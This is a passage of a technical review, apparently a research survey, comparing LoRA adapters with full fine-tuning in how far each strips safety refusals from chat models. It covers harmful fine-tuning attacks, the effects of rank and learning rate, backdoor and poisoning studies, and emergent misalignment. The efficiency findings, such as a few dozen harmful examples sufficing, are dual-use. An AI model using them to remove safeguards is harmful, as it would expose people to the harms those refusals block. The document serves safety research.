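The two methods may tie in TamperBench because both are close to the ceiling. With about 10% refusals left and answers rated near the top of the scale, there's little room above 0.82. The tie also doesn't show whether one method needs fewer examples or fewer steps to reach that score. Because the benchmark contains no Gemma 2 model, we don't know from it whether a LoRA run with better settings would catch up with full fine-tuning on Gemma 2.

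Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger models, though only with adapters. LoRA brought Qwen3 32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The larger models scored higher even though their runs used 30 search trials instead of 40 and 64 training examples instead of 1,350. Part of the increase in score probably comes from the larger models' better writing, which StrongREJECT rewards.

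Neither study directly compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on models above 9B. A likely reason is the amount of memory full fine-tuning needs at that size.

### Vision models in which LoRA was less safe

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that LoRA is a greater safety risk than full fine-tuning. They studied LLaVA 1.5, which joins an image encoder to Vicuna, a text-only chat model with 7 or 13 billion weights, so that it can answer questions about images. LLaVA's training then fine-tunes Vicuna on instructions and conversations that were not designed to be harmful, many of them about images.

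Zong and colleagues compared versions trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA on identical data, and tested them on text-only prompts. They used plain AdvBench instructions, the same instructions with a suffix telling the model to begin its answer in agreement, and the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, a set that also checks for needless refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, as judged by phrase matching.

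| Test | Size | Vicuna | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 7B | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| AdvBench | 13B | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 7B | 69.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 13B | 49.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 7B | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
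| XSTest, unsafe | 13B | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

On the original data, LoRA produced the less safe model in all six comparisons. Most of the differences are small in absolute terms. On plain AdvBench, the 13B model complied with about 11 of the 520 instructions after full fine-tuning and about 23 after LoRA, and each XSTest gap is nine questions. One such gap could easily be due to chance, but six in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even if the tests overlap in what they measure.

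In a follow-up, shown in the cleaned columns, Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the LLaVA training data, which came partly from other language models. They removed the 247 samples it flagged as unsafe and retrained all four models. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning largely disappeared, with LoRA slightly worse in three rows and slightly better in the other three. Plain AdvBench compliance dropped from 10.6% to 6.0% for the 7B LoRA model but barely changed for the fully fine-tuned model. Zong and colleagues infer that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data and so absorbs a few harmful samples more easily.

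The experiment supports the inference reasonably well, because removing the harmful samples removed the difference. But it doesn't show why the two methods differed. They may have moved the weights by different amounts even though they trained on the same data, and a higher learning rate could also make the adapters learn rare examples faster.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some support for the inference. They varied the number of harmful examples per category from 1 to 30. With one example per category, 13 in all, LoRA made every model except Gemma 2 substantially less safe, and its effect levelled off at five per category. AdaLoRA and ORPO needed more examples. The study did not compare these methods with full fine-tuning, so it shows that LoRA learns quickly from few examples but not that it learns faster than full fine-tuning.

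Zong's result and the TamperBench result are compatible. The harmful attacks in TamperBench used plenty of training data meant to remove refusals, so both methods had ample opportunity to remove them. In LLaVA, the harmful samples were a by-product of data collected for another purpose, and the models kept most of their refusals on plain AdvBench requests. When there are only a few harmful examples, how quickly a method learns them can make a visible difference.

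### A maths score as evidence about alignment

Nair and Tao claim the reverse, that full fine-tuning destroys a small model's alignment and adapters preserve it. They fine-tuned five models with 135 million to 2 billion weights on 10,000 maths problems, using full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each weight vector separately from its direction. They describe parameter-efficient fine-tuning as "a stability requirement" for models of this size.

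Nair and Tao's evidence about alignment comes from one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and one test, SVAMP, a set of maths word problems with tricky phrasing. The original model solved 2.33% of them. It solved none after full fine-tuning, 1.00% after LoRA and 1.33% after DoRA. Nair and Tao call this "Alignment Collapse" and say that full fine-tuning overwrites safety and robustness vectors. They never measured either kind of vector, and their tests include no harmful requests for a model to refuse.

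The result is weak evidence even about maths. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 problems, which would mean the model got 7 right before training and 0, 3 and 4 right afterwards. The same model solved 36% of GSM8K's multi-step grade-school problems, so it should be able to solve more than 2% of SVAMP. The low scores may therefore reflect answer format more than reasoning.

Full fine-tuning also raised Qwen2.5 0.5B's GSM8K score from 35.6% to 38.6%, almost as much as LoRA did (to 39.3%). In the two largest models, OLMo 1B and Gemma 2B, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on nearly every maths test. Nair and Tao say that their warning about full fine-tuning applies below roughly 500 million weights, and most of the chat models in the refusal experiments are far larger. Their results are useful evidence about stability in very small models, but not about refusals.

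### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Many people who fine-tune a chat model don't intend to change its refusals. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 work by Qi's group on fine-tuning with harmless data, some parameter-efficient methods seemed to damage safety even more than full fine-tuning did.

Taraghi and colleagues studied parameter-efficient methods on a larger scale. They first collected about 50,000 adapter configurations from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, to see what people use. About 48,000 of them used LoRA. They set the rank to 4, the most common value, and trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and the first Gemma) on two sets of ordinary conversations.

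The methods were LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning (a more elaborate form of prompt tuning). Discarding crashed runs and models that could no longer hold a conversation left 235 models. Each model answered 330 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 2 judged what share of the answers was safe.

The average safety score fell by 2.58 points on a scale of 100, which was not statistically significant, but the methods differed more clearly. LoRA and IA3 generally preserved or slightly improved safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to lower it. In paired tests, IA3 did better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did better than P-tuning. P-tuning was also the most variable, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points compared with 3.1 for IA3.

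The methods that trained fewer parameters were not consistently safer. Prompt tuning with 20 vectors trains about 4% as many parameters as a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices, yet it was riskier. IA3 sits between the two in size and was the most stable. Where a method intervenes and how it changes the model seem to matter more than how many parameters it trains, at least for harmless data.

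The effect also depended on the base model. Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly on average, and Llama 3's hardly changed. Mistral varied most. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, while P-tuning often made it much less safe. Mistral's documentation mentions no safety training, and its safety score started at 55, compared with 94 for Llama 3.

The averages also hide opposite changes in individual categories. Scores for requests about child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations fell significantly, while scores for malware rose. Fine-tuning 96 more models on programming data also lowered safety compared with the original models, and the researchers found no significant safety difference between these runs and matching conversation runs.

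Based on this evidence, Taraghi and colleagues recommend adapter-based methods over prompt-based ones. That advice is sound, but their experiments don't show whether adapters are safer than full fine-tuning, which they didn't test. The cleaned LLaVA runs did compare the two and found them about equal, and TamperBench includes harmless versions of both.

In their version, Hossain and colleagues trained the models on passages from books. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT over the harmless attacks and 0.85 over the malicious ones. The search kept the most harmful of up to 40 runs even when the data was harmless, so the 0.35 estimates how bad an unlucky choice of settings could be. That may be why it seems worse than the small average loss in the Hugging Face study, where Taraghi and colleagues averaged over six training recipes.

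### Why a method that forgets less still removes refusals

In 2024, Dan Biderman and others fine-tuned Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. They found that LoRA at the usual ranks learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's earlier abilities on general tests such as HellaSwag. When the training data is deliberately harmful, however, LoRA generally doesn't preserve more refusals than full fine-tuning, apart from the Gemma 2 result.

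In that experiment, forgetting means losing abilities unrelated to the new training data, as when a model trained on code gets worse at common sense. Harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, trains against refusals directly, because every example rewards a compliant answer to a request the model would have declined. Whether LoRA removes refusals therefore depends on how much it can learn, and removing them requires little learning.

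A rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B has about 8.4 million trainable parameters, or 524,288 per unit of rank. That is about 21,500 parameters per example when training on 390 examples, and about 645,000 when training on 13. Zhang and colleagues needed only 13 examples to change three of their four models substantially, which suggests that the training mostly redirects abilities the model already has.

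In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best LoRA score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Most of the effect was therefore already present with 64 examples.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the settings are right, and falls behind once the dataset contains more information than the adapter can store. Harmful training sets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples are small by this standard, so the near-tie in TamperBench and the 2-point gap without Gemma 2 are expected.

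Rank doesn't limit the size of a change either. Nair and Tao argue that LoRA keeps a model close to its original weights because the change obeys

$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\lVert B\rVert_F\,\lVert A\rVert_F$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The inequality is correct, but it sets no fixed limit, because *A* and *B* can keep growing for as long as training continues. A rank-1 adapter can push a weight matrix arbitrarily far along its one direction.

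A low-rank change is also more concentrated than a higher-rank change of the same overall size. If a change to a weight matrix has size 1 by the measure above and is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, as a full fine-tuning update might be, its strength in each direction is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If a rank-16 adapter spreads the same total evenly over 16 directions, the strength in each is 1/√16, or 0.25, about eight times as much. If those few directions are the ones that matter for refusals, the adapter can remove the refusals with a modest overall change that leaves most other abilities intact. That would explain how a method can forget less and still lose the refusals.

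Reece Shuttleworth and others found evidence of such concentration in 2024. After LoRA training, the weight matrices contained strong new directions nearly at right angles to the original ones. They called these intruder dimensions and did not see them after full fine-tuning. Nair and Tao use the same term but say that full fine-tuning produces intruder dimensions and LoRA filters them out. They report losses, gradient sizes and maths scores, none of which measures the directions in the weights, so there's little reason to prefer their account.

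Adapter capacity can't explain why ordinary LoRA failed to remove Gemma 2's refusals, since ORPO removed most of them at the same rank. The difference must lie in how the adapter was trained. Finding out whether Gemma 2's refusals are harder to remove with adapters in particular, or whether LoRA just needed longer training or larger steps, would require a search over settings like TamperBench's, with both adapters and full fine-tuning.

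An adapter's limited capacity should matter more when an attacker wants to add knowledge as well as remove refusals. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b included a lot of extra biology training, which could exceed the capacity of a small adapter that can easily remove refusals.

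## How adapter rank relates to the loss of refusals

The direct comparisons between adapters and full fine-tuning show little about the effect of rank. Zhang and colleagues used rank 16 throughout, and TamperBench searched over rank, learning rate and training length together. Other experiments vary the rank, but most measure something other than refusals, and several also change the size of the training steps.

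### What rank limits

An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to one weight matrix can have. It doesn't limit the size of the change, the number of matrices changed, or how varied the effects are after later layers have processed them. Suppose a rank-1 adapter adds 1 to each of two entries in a layer's state, and a later step replaces negative entries with zero, as many neural networks do. If a prompt's entries are 0.5 and −3, they become 0.5 and 0 without the adapter and 1.5 and 0 with it, so only the first entry changes. If another prompt's entries are −3 and 0.5, only the second entry changes. The adapter pushes both prompts' states in the same direction, but after the later step the effects are in different directions. In a real model this happens across thousands of entries and dozens of layers, so a rank-1 adapter that removes a model's refusals may have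 changed its behaviour along more than one dimension.

An adapter may also use less than its full rank. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 7B and computed the stable rank of *A* and *B*, which estimates how many directions carry most of a matrix's strength. With the Adam optimizer, it was about 3 to 5 out of a possible 8. He and colleagues cite evidence that when α stays constant, even high-rank adapters may settle on low-rank solutions. Doubling the rank may therefore add far fewer working directions than the increase in rank.

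### How the step size changes with rank

The multiplier α/*r* complicates any experiment that varies the rank, because it changes with the rank unless α is scaled to match. If α stays at 16, the multiplier falls from 2 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 64.

The effect on training depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the first step changes the weight matrix by −η(α/*r*)²*GA*ᵀ*A*. The matrix *A*ᵀ*A* is a sum of *r* terms, one for each row of *A*. If the random starting values in *A* have variance σ² at every rank, the average of *A*ᵀ*A* is *r*σ² times the identity matrix, and the average first step is

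$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W] = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} r\,\sigma^{2}\,G = -\eta\,\sigma^{2}\,\frac{\alpha^{2}}{r}\,G$$

At fixed α, the average first step is eight times smaller at rank 64 than at rank 8. Adam reduces this difference to a factor of about 8/√8, or 2.8. It moves each entry of *B* by about the learning rate, so the change in each weight is the multiplier α/*r* times a sum of *r* products with more or less random signs, and such sums grow roughly with √*r*.

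Kalajdzievski (2024) argues in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that the usual multiplier shrinks too much at high ranks, which slows learning. The paper instead uses a rank-stabilized multiplier, which divides α by √*r* and so cancels the *r* in the formula above. Many experimenters follow a third convention and set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2. The table compares the three conventions. Its last two columns give the rough size of the first step at rank 64 as a multiple of its size at rank 8.

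| Convention | Multiplier at rank 8 | Multiplier at rank 64 | Relative first step, gradient descent | Relative first step, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 16, multiplier α/*r* | 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| α = 2*r*, multiplier α/*r* | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| α = 16, multiplier α/√*r* | 5.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose α stays at 16, the learning rate is constant, and a model loses as many refusals at rank 8 as at rank 64. The extra rank may not matter, or it may remove more refusals while the smaller steps at rank 64 cancel the effect. If α is instead set to twice the rank, a greater loss of refusals at rank 64 may come entirely from larger steps.

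*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) includes an experiment in which the rank and LoRA's multiplier (α divided by the rank) changed together, although it concerns backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) rather than refusals. The experiment tested a variant of LoRA meant to remove backdoors from RoBERTa, an older language model. It kept α at 16, so the multiplier was 4 at rank 4 and 0.25 at rank 64. The backdoor attack succeeded slightly more often at rank 64 than at rank 4. Either the higher rank or the much smaller multiplier may have made the removal less effective. In another test, changing α between 16 and 64 made little difference, which is evidence against the multiplier being the cause. But that test changed the multiplier only fourfold, compared with sixteenfold in the rank experiment.

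### The best learning rate falls as the rank rises

Qu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a fair experiment requires retuning the learning rate at every rank. They mainly compared Muon, a newer optimizer, with Adam. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 maths examples and, separately, on 100,000 programming examples, using nine ranks from 2 to 512. At each rank they tried nine learning rates and reported the best result, averaged over three random seeds. They set α to twice the rank.

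With Adam, the best learning rates on maths at ranks 8, 64 and 512 were 50%, 10% and 7% of the best rate at rank 2. On programming, they were 50%, 30% and 10%. An experimenter who tuned the learning rate on maths at rank 8 and kept it at rank 64 would be using a rate about five times too high.

The decline is close to what the table above implies. If the best size for the weight change is about the same at every rank, the best learning rate with Adam and α = 2*r* should fall in proportion to 1/√*r*. From rank 2 to rank 512 that is a factor of 16, compared with the 14 and 10 that Qu and colleagues found. The true decline may be steeper, because the best rate at rank 2 was also the highest they tried. The argument is rough because the learning rates were widely spaced and the estimate covers only the first step, but it suggests that the rank-stabilized multiplier would need less retuning than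 the alternatives.

In a separate test in the same paper, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on maths with the same learning rate at every rank and measured how much commonsense reasoning the model lost. With Adam, the loss grew steadily with rank, which they take as evidence that higher-rank adapters learn more and forget more. But if α was again twice the rank, the high-rank adapters were also taking steps that were too large, which may explain some of the extra forgetting. With Muon, forgetting decreased as the rank rose to between 32 and 64 and only then increased, so even the direction of the relationship can depend on the optimizer.

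With the learning rate tuned separately for each method, the differences in forgetting were small. The original model averaged 63.5% on the commonsense tests. After maths training with Adam, the average fell to 57.7% with a rank-8 adapter and 56.8% with full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for the adapter was 50 times that for full fine-tuning, so a single rate would have badly handicapped at least one of them.

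In more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and its variants, He and colleagues similarly found that the results depended much more on the learning rate than on the other settings. So in a study of rank and refusals, a poorly chosen learning rate could easily have a larger effect than the rank.

### Refusals counted at known ranks

Kalajdzievski ran something close to a controlled experiment on rank, using Llama 2-Chat 7B with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices and the rank-stabilized multiplier. The ranks were 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, so the number of trained parameters rose from 20 million to 640 million. Both training sets were harmless. One was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other was the text of 100 news articles from September 2023.

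Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by having the original model predict each next word in a set of encyclopedia articles, then calculating how improbable those predictions were under the fine-tuned model. Forgetting increased with the number of trained parameters and training steps, and was lowest in the rank-8 model.

The increase was mostly a by-product of better learning. On OpenOrca, the results fit the line

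$$\text{forgetting} \approx 2.05 - 1.73 \times \text{training loss}$$

which explained about 95% of the variation, whatever the rank. Models that fitted the new data better had forgotten more, and high-rank adapters forgot more chiefly because they fitted the data better. If this holds for refusals too, rank would matter only through how well the adapter learns its training examples. A small adapter that learns a few hundred harmful examples thoroughly would then do as much damage as a large one.

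Kalajdzievski counted refusals only at rank 8, by reading the responses to 50 AdvBench instructions. The original model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24 and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything that the original had accepted, so they lost 25% and 50% of the original refusals. The original model's 32 refusals are surprisingly few, since Lermen and colleagues found that the original Llama 2-Chat models refused almost all of AdvBench. A different prompt format or definition of refusal could explain the difference. The counts are too small to measure the difference between the two datasets precisely.

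General forgetting is a poor measure of lost refusals. Training on news damaged the model's performance on ARC science questions much more than training on OpenOrca did, but OpenOrca made the model lose more of its refusals. Kalajdzievski attributes this to OpenOrca training the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. The curve relating rank to forgetting therefore can't be assumed to show how rank affects refusals.

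*SaLoRA* (2025) tests the model's internal state instead. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of the original Llama 2-Chat 7B to recognize unsafe prompts and their safe responses, then applied it to models fine-tuned with LoRA at different ranks. Its accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every attention layer. This shows that fine-tuning changed the features associated with safety, but the classifier may also have lost accuracy because the same information now lies in a slightly different direction. The drop doesn't measure how many refusals the model lost.

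The table puts these refusal counts next to the results of earlier experiments with known ranks.

| Experiment | Rank | Trained parameters | Result | Learning rate tuned for the rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalajdzievski, news articles | 8 | 20 million | Refusals fell from 64% to 48% | Only one rank scored |
| Kalajdzievski, OpenOrca | 8 | 20 million | Refusals fell from 64% to 32% | Only one rank scored |
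| Zhang and colleagues, harmful data, average of four models | 16 | Under 1% of the model | Unsafety score rose from 29% to 59% | Only one rank used |
| Hossain and colleagues, harmful data, average of 21 models | 8 to 64, chosen by search | Varied | Harmfulness score of 0.81 after training | Yes, together with the rank |

None of these is a controlled test of rank, and the rows don't form a curve because their models, training data and scoring all differ.

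In the fixed rank-16 comparison, LoRA left Llama 3.1 and Mistral almost exactly as unsafe as full fine-tuning did. If full fine-tuning behaves like an adapter of very high rank, those two models must become about equally unsafe at any rank above 16, unless the effect rises and then falls back. Any important effect of rank would then have to appear below 16. Taraghi and colleagues trained many adapters at rank 4, but on harmless conversations, so their results don't show how much less safe harmful fine-tuning could make a model at that rank.

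### Saturation, a threshold or a steady rise

There are three plausible shapes for the relationship between rank and lost refusals.

The loss of refusals could saturate at a very low rank, with rank 1 removing nearly all of them and higher ranks adding almost nothing. One would expect this if a small push in one direction per matrix is enough to turn refusals off. The near-tie at rank 16 is consistent with saturation, though it can't show whether the curve levels off at 1, 4 or 12. Research on adding refusals provides indirect evidence for saturation. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank 1 is enough to add refusals to a model, and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that rank has only a slight effect. However, removing refusals may not need the same number of directions as adding them.

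Adapters could instead remove refusals only at or above some threshold rank. If removing refusals required changing, say, six directions in an important matrix, adapters below rank 6 would mostly fail and those of rank 6 or higher would succeed. The threshold might look blurred in practice, because an adapter whose rank is too low for one matrix could compensate by changing another.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found a rank threshold for damage other than the loss of refusals. The researchers trained adapters of rank 4 to 512 on data that an attacker had corrupted to make the model generally worse. Performance was good at every rank with clean training data, but with corrupted data it dropped sharply once the rank fell below a certain value. A threshold for refusals would instead protect the low-rank models. Sharp changes with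 rank can therefore happen, but this result gives no reason to expect one for refusals.

Gemma 2 kept most of its refusals after ordinary LoRA training, so it is the best candidate for a model that loses them only at or above some minimum rank. But ORPO removed refusals at the same rank, 16, so any such minimum is no higher than 16. Researchers who tried only the ordinary training objective could have wrongly concluded that the rank was too low.

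The third possibility is a steady rise, with each increase in rank removing somewhat more refusals. Several experiments on other behaviours have this shape:

- In the corrupted-data study, models became steadily easier to backdoor as the rank rose.
- *Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack that uses poisoned training data to make a code-writing model produce insecure programs. For one type of security flaw, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 53.5% at rank 4 to 64.3% at rank 32.
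- *SPQR* (2025) tested image generators whose developers had trained them to avoid unsafe pictures. After further training on harmless data at ranks 4, 8 and 16, the models with higher-rank adapters lost more of this safety training.

The image experiment is the most relevant of these because it measures the loss of safety training, but it covers only a fourfold range of ranks and a very different kind of model. In the code experiment, an eightfold increase in rank had a modest effect, adding about 11 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to higher-rank adapters coming closer to full fine-tuning. But they used a fine-tuning toolkit's standard settings, and if those settings tie α to the rank and keep the learning rate constant, larger steps could produce the same rise even if the extra directions had no effect.

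Kalajdzievski's forgetting results also rise steadily, but Kalajdzievski fits them with a power law, a smooth curve that can't show a threshold even if there is one. The fit is very good over ranks 8 to 256, which makes a sharp jump in general forgetting unlikely within that range. The results don't cover ranks 1 to 7, where saturation and a threshold would look most different.

The best guess for harmful fine-tuning of ordinary chat models is that the loss of refusals stops increasing with rank at or below rank 16. The main evidence is that rank 16 already matches full fine-tuning on some of these models. In harmless fine-tuning, where the loss of refusals is a side effect and the models keep many of them, the loss seems more likely to rise steadily with rank. Both could be true, because even a small adapter may have all the capacity it needs when the training data teaches compliance directly.

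### Emergent misalignment and rank-1 adapters

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others reported that a rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained only to write insecure code may begin to praise AI domination over humans.

Emergent misalignment is a different behaviour from lost refusals. Researchers test for lost refusals by making harmful requests and checking whether the model declines, whereas they test for emergent misalignment by asking mostly ordinary questions and checking whether the answers are malicious or dangerous. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test prompt that a safe model should answer rather than refuse, in which a user says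 she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do.

Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate each response from 0 to 100 for alignment (safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. They counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and they excluded refusals from the calculation. A model could therefore have a high or low misalignment rate whether it refused every harmful request or complied with all of them.

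Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured how emergent misalignment varies with rank. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5 32B with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, collecting 800 responses at each rank. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows how often the models wrote insecure code, the narrow habit they were trained on.

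| Rank | Misaligned, all responses | Misaligned, prose responses only | Coherent | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 79 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 86 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 92 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 93 | 5.4 |

Misalignment fell as the rank rose. Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, and a shift from prose to code could make misalignment seem to disappear, but the prose column shows that the rate also fell among prose answers. In the main comparison of the same paper, rank-32 adapters produced 3.4% misaligned responses instead of the 5.1% found here, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring ranks mean little. The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is much too large to be sampling error.

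Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. On their account, it can fit the training data most easily by strengthening a general tendency toward bad behaviour that the model already has, while a higher-rank adapter can learn insecure coding without strengthening that tendency. The last column gives this some support, but the rates there are low and vary erratically.

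The step size may also contribute. The paper reports only one learning rate, for its rank-32 adapters, and that rate may not suit rank 1. The adapters used the rank-stabilized multiplier, which should make this less of a problem than with α/*r*.

The pattern did not hold even across the Qwen2.5 family. In the 7B and 14B models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The training data also mattered. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model produced almost no emergent misalignment (0.3%) on insecure code, but about 22% on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt point to the capacity of the training method combined with what they call representational distance, roughly how far the training task lies from the general misaligned behaviour inside the model. They reject the explanation that bad medical advice is visibly harmful while insecure code looks like ordinary code, because misalignment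 across four kinds of training data did not rise steadily with how openly harmful the examples were.

The four kinds of training data were insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. None of them trains a model to comply with requests it would have refused, so the fall in misalignment at high rank doesn't show that a high rank would preserve refusals better. Rank-16 adapters and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same results, which suggests that a high rank doesn't protect refusals.

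One of Drake and Eberstadt's measurements of the models' internal activations bears more directly on refusals. They compared the change caused by fine-tuning with the direction from the pretrained model to the chat model. All the fine-tuned chat models had moved strongly back toward the pretrained version, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, where −1 is a move straight back and 0 is an unrelated one. The cosine was about the same for rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning, and for insecure and secure code. The direction associated with emergent misalignment was nearly at right angles to the direction between the pretrained and chat models.

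If refusals depend on the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version, fine-tuning could weaken them without causing emergent misalignment, and we could learn little about one from a rank experiment on the other. But post-training changes much more than refusals, and Drake and Eberstadt didn't test whether their models still refused harmful requests.

The other measurement was the cosine between the change in activations and the misalignment direction. It fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64 but stayed positive, while full fine-tuning gave −0.10. No adapter tested moved the model in the same direction as full fine-tuning. So two methods can produce similar behaviour (here, almost no misalignment) through different internal changes. The inference that the refusal curve is flat above rank 16 assumes that full fine-tuning is a good substitute for a very high rank, and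 this result makes that assumption less secure.

### What a controlled test of rank would need

To distinguish saturation, a threshold and a steady rise, researchers would have to train the same chat model at many ranks, including 1, 2 and 4, and with full fine-tuning, using the same training data and adapting the same matrices each time. At each rank they would try the same number of learning rates and choose one without using the test requests, for example by the loss on harmful examples held out from training. Choosing the run with the fewest refusals would exaggerate the damage, especially at ranks where results vary more between runs.

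The amount of harmful data matters too. With a lot of it, training at any rank might remove nearly all the refusals, and the curve would look flat because there were none left to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA's effect levelled off at about five examples per category, so differences between ranks would probably be clearest with fewer examples than that. A good design would repeat the experiment with several amounts of data.

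Raising the rank also raises the number of trained parameters, but a second series of runs could separate their effects. In Llama 2 7B, rank-8 adapters on all 64 query and value matrices train 4.19 million parameters, and so do rank-64 adapters on only eight of those matrices. If the number of parameters matters rather than the rank, both should remove about the same share of refusals. The researchers would need to try several sets of eight matrices, because some layers may matter more for refusals than others.

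The test set would have to be fairly large. With 500 harmful requests and a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for one model and about 6 points for the difference between two. Refusal rates at neighbouring ranks may well differ by less than that. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help, as would fitting one curve through all the ranks instead of comparing them in pairs. Each model would also need a capability test and a check that its answers still make sense.

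The experiment would need a manageable amount of compute. Testing nine ranks at nine learning rates, with three seeds each, would take 243 runs. Qu and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on 100,000 maths examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, and a set of a few hundred harmful examples is hundreds of times smaller. Most of the work would be generating and judging about 120,000 answers, 500 per run.

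## Which layers and modules the adapter changes

An adapter's parameter count depends on its placement as well as its rank, so high-rank adapters on one layer can be the same size as low-rank adapters on all of them. In Llama 2 7B, rank-256 adapters on the seven matrices of a single layer train about 20 million parameters, the same number as rank-8 adapters on those matrices in all 32 layers. The total number of directions is also the same (7 × 256 = 224 × 8 = 1,792), although the rank-256 adapters have them all in one layer. A rank-8 adapter on one layer trains about 625,000 parameters, or 0.009% of the model's weights.

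### How a change in one layer reaches the later ones

Each layer adds its output to the state it receives instead of replacing that state. If *h* is the state entering a layer and *F*(*h*) is what the layer adds, the next layer receives *h* + *F*(*h*). Suppose an adapter further down has shifted *h* by δ. The state passed to the next layer then changes by

$$\delta + \big[F(h+\delta) - F(h)\big]$$

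The first term is the original shift, which passes on to the next layer. The second is the change in the layer's own output caused by its shifted input. This repeats at every later layer, so an adapter on layer 10 (counting from 0) of a 32-layer model changes what the 21 layers above it compute without changing their weights. The ten layers below compute the same states as before until the model writes a different word, which then becomes part of their input and changes their states too.

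The training method in *HARC* (2026) aligns two directions in a model's activations, one associated with harmful content and one with refusing. When the researchers applied it to layers 25 to 28 of a Llama model, the two directions also moved closer together in layers 29 to 31, while earlier layers barely shifted.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the same dependence in damaged models. They removed the refusals of six chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using rank-16 adapters and up to 100 harmful examples. While a damaged model answered a harmful request, they overwrote its state at one layer, for every word, with the original model's state at the same layer. Overwriting an early layer had little effect. Beyond a certain depth, refusals came back abruptly, even though all the layers above were still fine-tuned. That depth ranged from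 about halfway to about five-sixths of the way up the model. States taken from a harmless prompt did not bring refusals back.

### Separating safety from general ability in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat for particular places that refusals might depend on, to see how small those places are. This is difficult because declining a harmful request also takes ordinary language ability, so deleting the weights that matter most for refusals might just break the model.

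They therefore scored every weight twice. One score used harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and the other used ordinary instructions and answers. The score for a weight is its value times the gradient of the loss, ignoring the sign and averaged over examples:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

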